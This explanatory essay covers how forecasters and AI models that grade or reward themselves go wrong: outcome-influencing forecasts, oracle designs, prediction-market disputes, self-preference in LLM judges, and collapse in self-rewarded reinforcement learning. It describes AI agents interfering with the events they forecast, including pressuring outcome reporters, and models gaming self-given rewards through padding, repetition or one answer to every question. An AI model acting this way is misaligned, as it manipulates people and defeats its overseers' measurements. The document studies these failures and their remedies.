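Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.5. An honest forecaster reports 0.5 and expects a score of 0.25. If the forecaster can secretly turn 60% of failures into successes, the chance of success rises to 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. The best report is then 0.8, and the interference improves the expected score from 0.25 to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

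This forecaster still reports honestly, so it incurs no penalty for misreporting, but its interference has reduced the rest of its expected score, q(1 − q), which no report alone could change. It is also perfectly calibrated, since 80% of the events it calls 80% likely do happen. The interference therefore can't be detected from the record of forecasts and outcomes.

The remainder is largest when q is 0.5 and falls to zero as the outcome becomes certain. A forecaster can therefore improve the expected score by making an event more certain either to happen or not to happen. If an event has only a 20% chance, making it happen in 60% of the cases where it otherwise wouldn't would raise the chance to 68% but worsen the expected score from 0.16 to about 0.22, so the forecaster would score better by preventing the event.

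An AI agent that only submits probabilities can't heat a thermometer to change the reading that settles a prediction, but one that can send email, post online or spend money has more ways to interfere, including pressuring the people who report the outcome. The Straits Times mentions an Israeli journalist who said Polymarket users had pressed him to change a story about missile strikes.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

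A forecast can also affect the outcome simply because people read it. If a respected forecaster announces that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave a general mathematical treatment of such cases in *Performative Prediction*. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data would leave it unchanged. They call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest error of all possible models, given how people would react to each one.

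Suppose the bank's chance of failing is 0.1 + 0.8p, where p is the published forecast. Publishing a forecast of 30% makes the chance 34%. Publishing 34% raises it to 37.2%, and further corrections lead towards 50%, where the forecast and the chance agree. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable point in this way if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the error measure is suitably well behaved. When the response is stronger, retraining may never settle.

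Stability isn't what the Brier score rewards, however:

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of failure | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The 50% forecast is the only one that matches the probability it brings about, but it has the worst expected score. An agent that wants a good score would announce either that the bank is safe or that it will fail. It would have no reason to prefer either announcement, even though the choice matters to the bank's customers.

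In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) pointed out that a stable model can be far from optimal, and found conditions under which a developer can minimise the error directly, with people's reactions included. This is useful if the error measures something the developer wants to reduce. In the bank example, minimising the error directly would only help the agent find the two extreme forecasts.

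In *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) looked for scoring rules that favour the self-consistent forecast instead. They showed that, for yes-or-no questions, such rules can bring the best-scoring report as close as desired to a self-consistent one, provided the forecast's influence is limited. This is impossible in general when there are more than two possible outcomes. Even when a forecast matches its consequences, those consequences can be bad. The bank has a 50% chance of failing if the forecaster announces the self-consistent forecast, compared with 10% if the forecaster announces that it is safe.

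### Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

*Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) proposes removing the incentive instead of correcting for it. An oracle here is an AI system that only answers questions. The paper's counterfactual oracle gives its answer, and then a random draw decides whether people read it. Usually they do, and the oracle receives a fixed score whatever it said. Occasionally nobody reads the answer, and the oracle is scored against what then happens.

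Only sealed answers affect the score, and they can't influence anyone, so the oracle does best by answering as if nobody will read its answer. This restores the assumption behind the Brier score's honesty proof. Since the oracle answers before the draw, it can't choose to be honest only in the sealed rounds.

The drawback is that the answer describes a world in which nobody read it. If the bank has a 10% chance of failing without a published forecast, the oracle's forecast is 10%. When people read that forecast, the chance rises to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 18%. The difference is small for a question about tomorrow's weather but large for any question about how people will respond to the answer. Sealed rounds also produce scores slowly. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that it takes roughly 350 resolved questions to detect a modest advantage over the market, which would mean 35,000 rounds if one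 in a hundred were sealed.

The design also blocks only the influence an agent has through its answer. An agent that can act in other ways could still heat the thermometer in a sealed round to get a better score. The argument therefore holds only if the oracle has no other influence on the world and optimizes only for the current round's score. Those conditions are reasonable for a program that returns one number, but they rule out most of what people want an AI agent to do.

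### What would have helped

Using several instruments would probably have prevented the Paris payouts. If the rules had taken the median of three stations, heating one sensor could not have raised the result above the higher of the other two readings. The stations would have to be far apart, because three sensors on the same unguarded fence would add little protection. Critics quoted by Ta Nea pointed out that after the move to Le Bourget, the bets still depended on a single source.

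Averaging readings over time also helps against brief interference. A daily maximum is especially vulnerable because a single high reading decides it. Adding 5°C to a sensor's readings for 12 minutes raises that hour's average by only 1°C. On 15 April, that would probably have left the evening's hourly average below the afternoon's highest. Polymarket already uses time-averaged prices to settle bets on whether an asset such as bitcoin will rise or fall over a short period. Someone could still heat a sensor gently for several hours, but would be more likely to get caught.

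More precise criteria would not have helped in the thermometer case, where the rules were already clear. They would help in cases like Strategy's, where one sentence could specify whether a sale counts if the company discloses it late, and how long resolvers should wait for evidence. No set of rules covers everything, so Polymarket sometimes publishes clarifications after trading has begun. It says these can't change a question's fundamental intent, but the dispute can be entirely about what that intent was, as with "permanent" in the Iran question. The platform can also see who stands to gain when it issues a clarification.

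Barring people from voting on disputes they have bet on would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but a ban is hard to enforce when voters are anonymous. Polymarket's rival Kalshi decides disputes itself, which gives traders a known company to hold responsible, but that company has its own commercial interests. A later OpenZeppelin audit describes a newer UMA system for Polymarket that can restrict who proposes outcomes. That may reduce careless proposals, but it doesn't address bets held by the people who vote on disputes. Instead of letting voters bet, an operator could address Scout's complaint about lazy voters more simply by paying identified reviewers for their time, mixing in old questions with known answers, and no longer hiring reviewers who get those wrong.

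Organisers of AI forecasting contests can correct a verdict more easily than Polymarket can, because they don't have to take back anyone's winnings. They could have re-resolved the Paris questions using neighbouring stations, or annulled them for every entrant.

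## Language models that grade their own answers

No market or weather station can settle whether a summary is clear or whether medical advice leaves out something important. To avoid the cost of human examiners, developers often have a language model, called a judge model, grade the output of language models. Sometimes the judge is the same model that wrote the answer. It may then rate its own answer above a better one, which researchers call self-preference, or overlook a mistake it would have caught in someone else's work.

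Judge models grade answers in three main formats. In a pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers. In direct scoring, it gives a single answer a mark, such as 7 out of 10. With a rubric, it checks whether the answer meets each requirement on a list, such as "the reply contains no commas".

### Deserved and undeserved votes

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models could recognise their own summaries of news articles and tended to prefer them. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) summarise the study as finding that stronger recognition went with stronger preference and that further training intensified both.

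A model that prefers its own answer isn't always biased, because its answer may be better. Later studies therefore compare the judge's vote with an outside standard, such as an answer key or a software test. A vote for the judge's own answer is justified if that answer is better by the standard, and unjustified if it is worse. Where no exact standard exists, researchers often use a panel of other models. Barzdukas and colleagues did this when they had Llama-3.1-8B compare its own news summaries with those of GPT-3.5. A panel is a weaker standard than an answer key, because its members may share the judge's errors.

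### Approving one's own failures

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models from five families answer the same tasks and then judge everyone's answers. For each judge they looked only at requirements that an answer had failed, and calculated

share of its own failures that the judge approves / average share of unrelated models' failures that it approves.

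A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient with every model. "Unrelated" excludes models from the judge's own family, because the judge may favour them too.

Two of the three task sets have exact standards. In IFEval, a program can check whether a reply followed instructions such as the one about commas. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems. The study used 177 of them, with 5,685 tests in all. The judges read each program and predicted whether it would pass each test. The table shows results for six of the twelve judges on LiveCodeBench.

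| Judge | Own failures approved | Unrelated models' failures approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

The ratio measures favouritism and is a poor guide to accuracy. Gemma is fair only in that it approves half of the failing programs, whoever wrote them. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, right on 97% of all tests, but it also had the highest ratio of the twelve. By Bayes' rule, GPT-5's approval multiplies the odds that a program passes a test by up to 53 (1/0.0188) if another company's model wrote it, but by at most 2.6 (1/0.38) if GPT-5 wrote it.

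The misunderstanding that caused an error in GPT-5's program can also lead GPT-5 to approve the program. Another model's program is more likely to contain a different mistake, which GPT-5 can detect. GPT-5 can therefore miss more errors in its own programs without favoring its own text.

The figure of 20 is also less certain than it looks. Pombal and colleagues calculated its interval, 16.6 to 24.6, as if every test were independent evidence, but a judge that misreads one program may wrongly approve many of its tests. GPT-5 failed 337 tests, about as many as ten average problems contain, so its 128 wrong approvals may come from a few misunderstandings.

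On IFEval the ratios ran from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were clearly above 1. The third set, HealthBench, grades medical advice on matters that include tone, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five judges as the standard. After they allowed for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 still gave itself 4.6 points too many out of 100. It was already eight points ahead of the next model, so this didn't change its rank. Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 points too many, which moved it from tenth place to about fifth in its own ranking. The two Llama models graded their own answers more strictly than other models' answers, with ratios of 0.71 and 0.80.

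The study also looked at which outputs attract the most leniency:

- **Length.** On LiveCodeBench, the ratio rose from 0.9 for the shortest quarter of the judges' own programs to 5.3 for the longest. It rose only from 0.96 to 1.10 on HealthBench and showed no trend on IFEval.
- **Familiarity.** Some researchers had suggested that judges favour any text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. Among the most predictable quarter of texts, the ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, so predictability isn't the whole explanation for code. On the other two sets it was close to 1.
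- **Self-recognition.** On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for programs that the judge recognised as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. The differences were smaller elsewhere.

The last result fits what Panickssery and colleagues found, but it doesn't show that recognition causes the leniency. A program that takes the judge's usual approach is both easier for the judge to recognise and more likely to contain its usual mistakes.

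Comparisons with human judgment also show this bias, though less consistently. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human preferences on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. In nine of the twelve combinations it examined of a judge and a related model, the judge favoured the related model by 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points. But GPT-4o mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points while marking down those of GPT-4, an older related model, by 7.0, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own. Only one person labelled each pair before a colleague reviewed it, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be differences of taste. The bias was strongest for overall quality and naturalness, where taste matters most, but the results on code show that objective criteria don't remove it.

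### Guesswork that looks like preference

Suppose a judge compares its own wrong answer to a hard maths problem with a correct one, can't tell which is right, and picks at random. It will vote for its own answer half the time, so a researcher who counts these votes would report 50% unjustified self-preference in a judge that has no preference. This is a serious problem for the measurement, because unjustified votes occur only on questions that the judge answered badly, and it probably finds those hard to grade too.

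Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, add a control group to separate self-preference from ordinary judging errors. They take a question on which the judge's answer was worse than a rival's, and find another model whose answer was also worse than the rival's. The judge then compares that model's answer with the rival's. If the judge picks its own worse answer 50% of the time and the other model's 45% of the time, only the 5-point difference counts as self-preference.

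They reran four earlier studies with this control. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared, leaving 10.4%, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. The abstract words this confusingly, but the conclusion is clear that 10.4% is the part above the control group. The average hides large differences between judges:

| Judge and task | Average probability of voting for its own worse answer | Excess over the control group |
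|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, maths | 30.6% | −5.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, maths | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B, following instructions | 22.3% | +11.9 points |
| GPT-4, one-sentence news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

For Qwen2.5 32B, more than half of the original effect remained. The negative results pull the average down, so the real share of a particular judge's bias may be more than a tenth. The maths result for Qwen2.5 72B is based on only 20 questions.

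The last row comes from a rerun of the 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were each more likely to vote for another model's inferior summary than for their own, the reverse of self-preference. This weakens the original finding but doesn't refute it, because the rerun covers only summaries that GPT-5 had rated as worse, between 59 and 173 for each judge and news source, and GPT-5 comes from the same company as both judges.

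The April study by Pombal and colleagues doesn't cite this objection but answers part of it. Its ratio compares a judge's leniency towards its own failures and towards other models' failures, so a judge that guessed equally on both would score 1. But the failures may differ in difficulty. GPT-5 fails few tests, and its mistakes are probably subtler than a weak model's.

One of the study's additional checks closely resembles the January control group. On the 209 tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed, GPT-5 was 5.5 times as likely to approve its own program as Claude's. The same comparison with Qwen 3 235B gave a ratio of 12.3. Easy comparisons with weak models therefore inflate the headline figure of 20, but a large effect remains. The evidence is weaker for most other judges. On HealthBench, when Pombal and colleagues compared each judge only with models of similar quality, the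 ratio stayed clearly above 1 for only four of the twelve judges.

This check can't separate a model's preference for its own text from a repeated misunderstanding, because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. Roytburg and colleagues tried restricting their control group to answers with the same mistake as the judge's. The results were similar but less precise, which suggests that repeated misunderstanding doesn't fully explain what they found on their tasks. For code, researchers could copy GPT-5's bug into a program written in another model's style and see whether GPT-5 still approves it.

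The difference between a judge that guesses on the questions it got wrong and one that favours itself matters to anyone trying to fix the judge. It matters less to someone deciding whether to trust a model's grade for itself, because both kinds of judge approve many wrong answers.

### Fixing the judge, and what else changes

The most common remedy is a panel of judges. When Pombal and colleagues replaced single judges with the majority vote of five judges from different families, the ratio for GPT-5's programs fell from 20.2 to 4.2. On IFEval, none of the reductions was large enough to rule out chance. Judges on a panel still share some errors, and the best panel that Mikhailov and colleagues tested agreed with people slightly less well than the best single judge. Discarding the requirements that judges disagreed on also reduced self-preference on IFEval, but those may be the requirements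 that most need careful judging.

Barzdukas and colleagues tried to change the judge from inside. They added a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity while it compared summaries. They constructed the vectors in two ways and also tested two simpler remedies. These are the results when the prompt hid who had written each summary, together with those for retraining:

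| Remedy | Unjustified votes for itself that changed | Justified votes for itself that changed | Correct votes for the other model that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, averaged vector | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Steering, optimised vector | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Retraining on examples | 49% | 11% | 8% |

An ideal remedy would score 100%, 0% and 0%. The averaged vector mostly makes the model vote against itself, whether or not its summary is better. Retraining fixed only half of the unjustified votes but spoiled far fewer good ones than the vector did. A written reminder about self-preference changed none of the unjustified votes. These results come from one small judge model and one kind of task.

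More reasoning by the judge doesn't reliably help either. Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced self-preference in some models and increased it in others, notably those in the Qwen family. In the April study, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on IFEval rose from 84% at its default reasoning setting to 92% at low, medium or high effort, but its ratio also rose, from about 1.0 to about 1.6. The extra reasoning seems to have removed more of its errors about other models' replies than about its own.

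A judge's explanation can be a coherent argument for the wrong verdict, so it is weak evidence that the verdict is right. Mikhailov and colleagues gave people the explanations behind verdicts that human annotators had rejected. Readers could identify the judge's verdict from 87% of these explanations, while only 2% pointed to the correct verdict.

### Mistakes a model would catch in someone else's work

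A model can also miss errors in its own answer when it has no other answer to compare it with. Huang and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that models couldn't fix their reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying sometimes made their answers worse. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites both this paper and a 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues, which found no cases where prompting a model for feedback on its own answers led it to correct them successfully, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction.

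Some arithmetic shows how a review can do harm. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first, *f* the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils. The share that is right afterwards is

a + (1 − a)f − ah.

If a model gets 80% of its answers right, then fixes 30% of the wrong ones and spoils 10% of the right ones when it reviews them, its accuracy falls to 78%. Review raises accuracy only if *f*/*h* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the starting accuracy, *f* is the share of wrong answers fixed and *h* is the share of right answers spoiled. In this example *f*/*h* is 3, but it would have to be more than 4. The threshold rises with starting accuracy, and is 19 for a model that starts with 95% right.

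A model may miss an error because it doesn't know better, or because something stops it from using what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these by planting the same error in two places. In one version the user claims that 1 + 1 is 3, and in the other the model's own reply contains the claim. The "blind spot" is

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own / accuracy when it is the user's).

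If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 20% of the time after its own, its blind spot is 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without special training in step-by-step reasoning.

Adding "Wait" after the error planted in a model's answer reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 57% to 90%, close to that of DeepSeek's reasoning model. The models could therefore often produce the right answer. Tsui traces the failure to training examples, which mostly show polished answers and rarely show a writer correcting a mistake. Further training on 5,306 examples that included such corrections cut the blind spot of one small Llama model by 76%. Reasoning models, which learn from many such examples, had little or no blind spot.

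These numbers describe planted errors. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The rest might reflect missing knowledge, so presenting an answer as someone else's will probably help models catch only a small share of their real mistakes. The test also differs from ordinary grading because it measures whether the model corrects itself without being asked to check. The model can respond to a user's error in a new turn, but it has to interrupt its own reply to correct itself.

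Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked for a verdict directly. Models wrote fixes for real software problems and rated the chance that each fix was correct on a scale from 0 to 10. Tests then showed which fixes worked. For a randomly chosen pair of one working and one failing fix, this is how often the working one got the higher rating, with ties counted as half:

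| When the model gave the rating | Working fix rated higher |
|---|---|
| In a new conversation, with the fix in the user's message | 99% |
| Later in the same conversation | 92% |
| In the same reply as the fix | 89% |

Ratings rose most for failing fixes, where extra leniency does the most harm. The bias depended on whether the fix appeared in the model's own part of the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had just written the fix. Simply telling the model "you wrote this" had little effect. A developer who tests a judge on stored examples from other models will therefore overestimate how well it reviews its own work. More reasoning didn't consistently help. This doesn't contradict Tsui, because Tsui's reasoning models corrected errors while still working on an answer, and Khullar and colleagues asked for ratings of finished work.

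*Cross-Context Review* recommends starting a new conversation for the review. This is an easy improvement, but it doesn't make the model an independent judge of its own work. The judges in the April study also saw each answer in a fresh prompt that didn't name its author, and GPT-5 still approved 38% of its own failed tests on LiveCodeBench.

### When a second look helps

Self-checking is most useful when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Factoring 8,051 by hand takes some work, but anyone can confirm the answer 83 × 97 with one multiplication. Someone who got the factors wrong can still multiply correctly, so the check doesn't repeat the original mistake. But rereading an estimate of next year's oil price adds little, because the review requires the same knowledge and judgment as the estimate.

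Answers that a program can check easily may be hard for a language model to check by reading alone. On IFEval, where a program can check every requirement, Gemma 3 27B wrongly judged that its own replies met 94 of the 99 requirements they had failed. Developers therefore need to measure how many wrong answers a model rejects before they rely on its checks.

A tool can help by supplying evidence that the model didn't have when it answered. A short program can count the commas in a reply, and running code on a test case can reveal a bug that its author missed when rereading it. The result doesn't depend on what the model believes about its answer, as long as the model can't alter the tool or misreport its output. But the tool runs only the check it's given. If a model misunderstands a request for prices without tax and writes both a program and its tests to include tax, the program will pass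 every test even though its prices are wrong.

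## Training on rewards a model gives itself

When a developer trains a model on its own mistaken judgment of an answer, the model can learn the mistake, whereas the same misjudgment in a test makes only one score wrong.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, and a grader gives each one a reward. A program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest less likely. If there is an answer key, the grader can give a maths answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. But answer keys are expensive, and may not exist for the hardest questions, so researchers have tried letting the model supply the reward itself.

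### Three rewards without an answer key

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had Meta's Llama 2 70B mark its own answers. After learning from a few thousand human-written examples, it went through this loop twice:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new requests in the style of the human ones.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each.
3. It marks every answer from 0 to 5, three times over, and a program averages the marks.
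4. Training makes the answer with the highest mark more likely and the one with the lowest mark less likely.

GPT-4 compared the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model won 9.94% of comparisons before the loop, 15.38% after one round and 20.44% after two. Its answers also more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers tend to get higher scores. The human judges, who were the researchers themselves, also preferred the later versions in a blind comparison of answers to 50 requests. Two rounds are too few to show whether the loop eventually breaks down. The researchers also used Claude 2, another company's model, to help decide when to stop training, so the loop wasn't fully self-contained.

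Maths allows a simpler reward, because a program can compare final answers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used agreement among a model's own answers:

1. The model answers a question 64 times.
2. A program treats the most frequent final answer as correct.
3. It picks 32 of the 64 answers and gives each a reward of 1 if it matches that answer and 0 otherwise.
4. The model trains on these rewards, and the updated model votes in the next round.

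Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, after training on those same problems without their answers. Because it had already seen the problems, its 40.2% isn't comparable with the score of a model that hadn't. Training on one test also raised scores on others, which is better evidence of a general gain. However, the same model fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

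The third reward is confidence. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, measure how far these probabilities are from treating all *V* tokens as equally likely:

−(1/*V*) × the sum of ln(*V* × *p*) over all tokens

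With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0, 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.51, and 0.99 and 0.01 score 1.61. The Intuitor method averages this score over a whole answer, compares seven answers to the same question, and makes the more confident ones more likely. The table shows how Qwen2.5-3B performed after training on 7,500 maths problems with different rewards.

| Reward in training | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | MATH500 (harder maths) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
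|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| True answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Agreement with the most frequent answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Own confidence | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

Training on either self-made reward produced maths scores within four percentage points of those from training on the answer key. Training on the confidence reward also improved the model's programming, even though that training didn't include any.

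### What a vote does to a wrong answer

Suppose 60% of a model's answers to a question give the same wrong number and 40% give the right one. In a vote of 15 answers, the wrong number wins about 79% of the time. When it wins, each wrong answer earns a reward of 1 and each right answer earns 0, so training makes the wrong answer more common and the next vote more lopsided.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that an update carried to its limit would multiply the odds of the winning answer by a fixed factor. Real updates go only part of the way. If each round multiplies the odds by 1.5, a number chosen for illustration, the error grows like this:

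| Votes the wrong answer has won in a row | Its share of answers | Its chance of winning the next vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 79% |
| 1 | 69% | 94% |
| 2 | 77% | 99% |

The right answer may win the first vote, which brings the odds back to 50–50. Across all possible sequences of votes, the wrong answer eventually takes over in about 89% of cases. A larger vote makes this worse because it more reliably picks the answer the model gives more often. With 64 answers, the wrong one wins the first vote about 95% of the time.

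The same arithmetic explains the early gains. If the right answer starts with 60% of the votes, it takes over in about 89% of cases. On a test with 70 questions of this kind and 30 on which the wrong answer starts with 60%, average accuracy rises from 54% to about 66%. The right answer will usually win even with 30% of the votes if the wrong answers are scattered over many different numbers, so a model with low average accuracy can gain a lot.

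Experiments on single questions mostly fit this account. He et al. trained a small model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. On 22 of them, the model kept its initial answer, right or wrong, and became more certain of it. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a case in which the majority vote was wrong on almost every question. As Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on AIME 2025, the share of its answers that agreed with each other rose towards 100%, while its accuracy fell to zero.

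This arithmetic treats each question separately, though, so it predicts that accuracy on a mixed set will rise and then level off near the share of questions for which the right answer was the model's most common answer at the start. It doesn't explain why a model that has improved would later get worse on questions it used to answer correctly.

### The same answer to every question

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a vote much like TTRL's, using 16 problems per step and 32 answers to each. They compared it with the same model trained on true answers, and tested both on competition problems outside the training sets.

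On two of the three training sets, the self-rewarded model matched the peak accuracy of the model trained with the answer key. With each set, its peak accuracy was about twice its accuracy before training. On the third set, DAPO, which is harder and has 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose about as fast as with true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the model trained with the answer key kept improving. Accuracy also collapsed when the self-rewarded model trained for more than two passes through the easier MATH set.

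The reward the model gave itself jumped just as its accuracy began to collapse. A developer who watched only that reward would have thought training was improving the model. When Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs, they found nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This maximizes the reward, because a model that answers "1" to every question always agrees with itself. A forecaster that resolves its own questions can get a perfect Brier score in a similar way.

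He et al., some of whom had worked on TTRL, repeated the experiment with a smaller, newer model and five self-made rewards, each with its own tuned settings. Nearly every setting they tried eventually made the model worse. Even when they combined the choices that had kept training most stable, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

The rewards failed in different ways. One reward was the probability the model gave its whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Each extra token lowers that product, so the model learned to write very short answers. Two others rewarded low average uncertainty per token, and the model padded its answers with repetition, which is easy to predict. Voting and Intuitor's confidence measure lasted longest. Zhao and colleagues saw no sign that their model was exploiting its confidence reward, but they trained on fewer problems, so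 the failure may not have had time to appear.

### Why more questions can make it worse

He et al. trained a model on rewards it gave itself, using sets of 32 to 16,384 problems for 600 steps each. The model stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more, although more training data usually helps.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes an explanation for why a model's answers to different questions can shift in the same direction. Some parameters mainly affect one question, while others push all answers the same way, for example towards a favourite number. With *N* questions, the model's preference on each question receives only 1/*N* of the training signal, but the shared push receives the signal from all of them. With more questions, the model therefore settles on a separate answer to each one more slowly, which gives the shared push more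 time to grow.

In Ding's simplest model, each question has two possible answers and three samples vote. Let *p* be the share of samples that give a question's leading answer. That answer gains ground at a rate proportional to

*F* = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1),

which is highest, at about 0.096, when *p* is 79%. In simulations, collapse began when the number of questions exceeded roughly

2.6 / (λ² × ln(0.096/*F*)),

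where λ measures how strongly the shared parameters affect each answer. If λ is 0.1, a value chosen for illustration, a model that gives its leading answers 60% of the time collapses with more than about 370 questions. At 75% the threshold is about 10,000, and above 79% the model never collapses. This fits the finding by He and colleagues that some base models, which start out less certain of their answers, collapsed sooner than versions with further training.

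Ding also tested the idea in a small neural network. Removing the shared push prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. In that network, however, collapse occurred more often than the theory predicted. Nobody has shown that the same mechanism explains what happened to Qwen on DAPO, though the mechanism would produce a single answer to every question.

Small training sets seem to stop errors from spreading to other questions, but they don't make the votes correct. AIME has only 30 problems a year, and the model trained on the 2025 set ended up getting none of them right. He et al. tested whether errors spread by training on 32 problems for which nearly all the initial votes were wrong. Soon every vote on those problems was wrong, but the model's scores on two other tests rose.

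### Bringing out what the model already knows

That last result supports the main defence of self-rewarded training. If a model improves elsewhere while training on wrong answers, the improvement can't come from learning the right ones. The model may instead be learning to set out its reasoning, finish its responses and settle on one answer.

In a more extreme example from Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 0.2% of GSM8K's arithmetic problems before training, 74.7% after training with true answers, and 71.1% after training on its own confidence. Rewarding confidence can hardly have taught it arithmetic. Before training, it responded to chat-style questions with repetitive nonsense, so most of the ability was probably already there, hidden by the way it answered.

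Some evidence suggests that such training does more than make a model commit to its initial favourites. Zuo and colleagues found that models could end up more accurate than their own initial majority vote, because the vote improved during training. What the model learned on one question may have helped it on others. They also claimed that TTRL enables "unbounded lifelong learning on large-scale datasets", but less than a year later, an overlapping team found in the 2026 study that large datasets were where the method collapsed.

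### How far a few outside answers go

The simplest remedy uses true answers only to decide when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and checked the model's accuracy on them during training. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test, so stopping at the peak on these problems preserved most of the gain on the other tests. If accuracy is around 30%, a sample of this size has a standard error of at most about 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but too large to find the exact best step. Stopping at the peak doesn't correct the wrong answers the model has already settled on.

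Outside answers are hard to avoid altogether. He et al. propose using the training step at which a model collapses as a quick test of how well it would respond to training with true answers, and say the test requires no answer key. But they define collapse as the point where the accuracy of the self-given reward drops below 1%, and measuring that accuracy requires the true answers.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes monitoring the leading answer's share of the votes and how often the leading answer changes, neither of which requires an answer key. A developer can use these measures to spot unsettled questions, but not to tell whether a model that answers consistently is right or wrong.

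Other remedies change the training itself. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on every question and kept those votes as fixed labels. Training became much more stable and the results were about as good. Zhao and colleagues instead used a fixed copy of the original model to measure confidence, and this failed. After about 100 steps, the model in training learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answer, which raised its reward while its accuracy collapsed. Such padding doesn't help when the labels are fixed, because they reward only one final answer per question. But a fixed confidence grader scores any text, so the model can learn to produce text that the grader overrates.

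Training only on the easiest third of the DAPO problems also helped. The model had not collapsed after three passes and did about as well as one trained on the whole set with true answers. Shafayat and colleagues could pick these problems without an answer key by choosing those on which the model's answers agreed most. This probably works because answers with strong agreement are usually correct. However, this selection leaves out the hard problems, for which answer keys are scarcest.

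A developer can also reward rare answers, so that the model doesn't abandon them too soon. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) prove for a simplified model that methods which treat all answers alike can keep the right answer from disappearing, but can't displace a wrong answer that the model gives most of the time. When they trained a model on MATH-500 with a bonus for rare answers, it didn't collapse. It was more likely to produce at least one right answer in 32 attempts, but a single attempt was less likely to be right than without the bonus. The bonus is therefore most useful when something outside the model can pick out the right answer.

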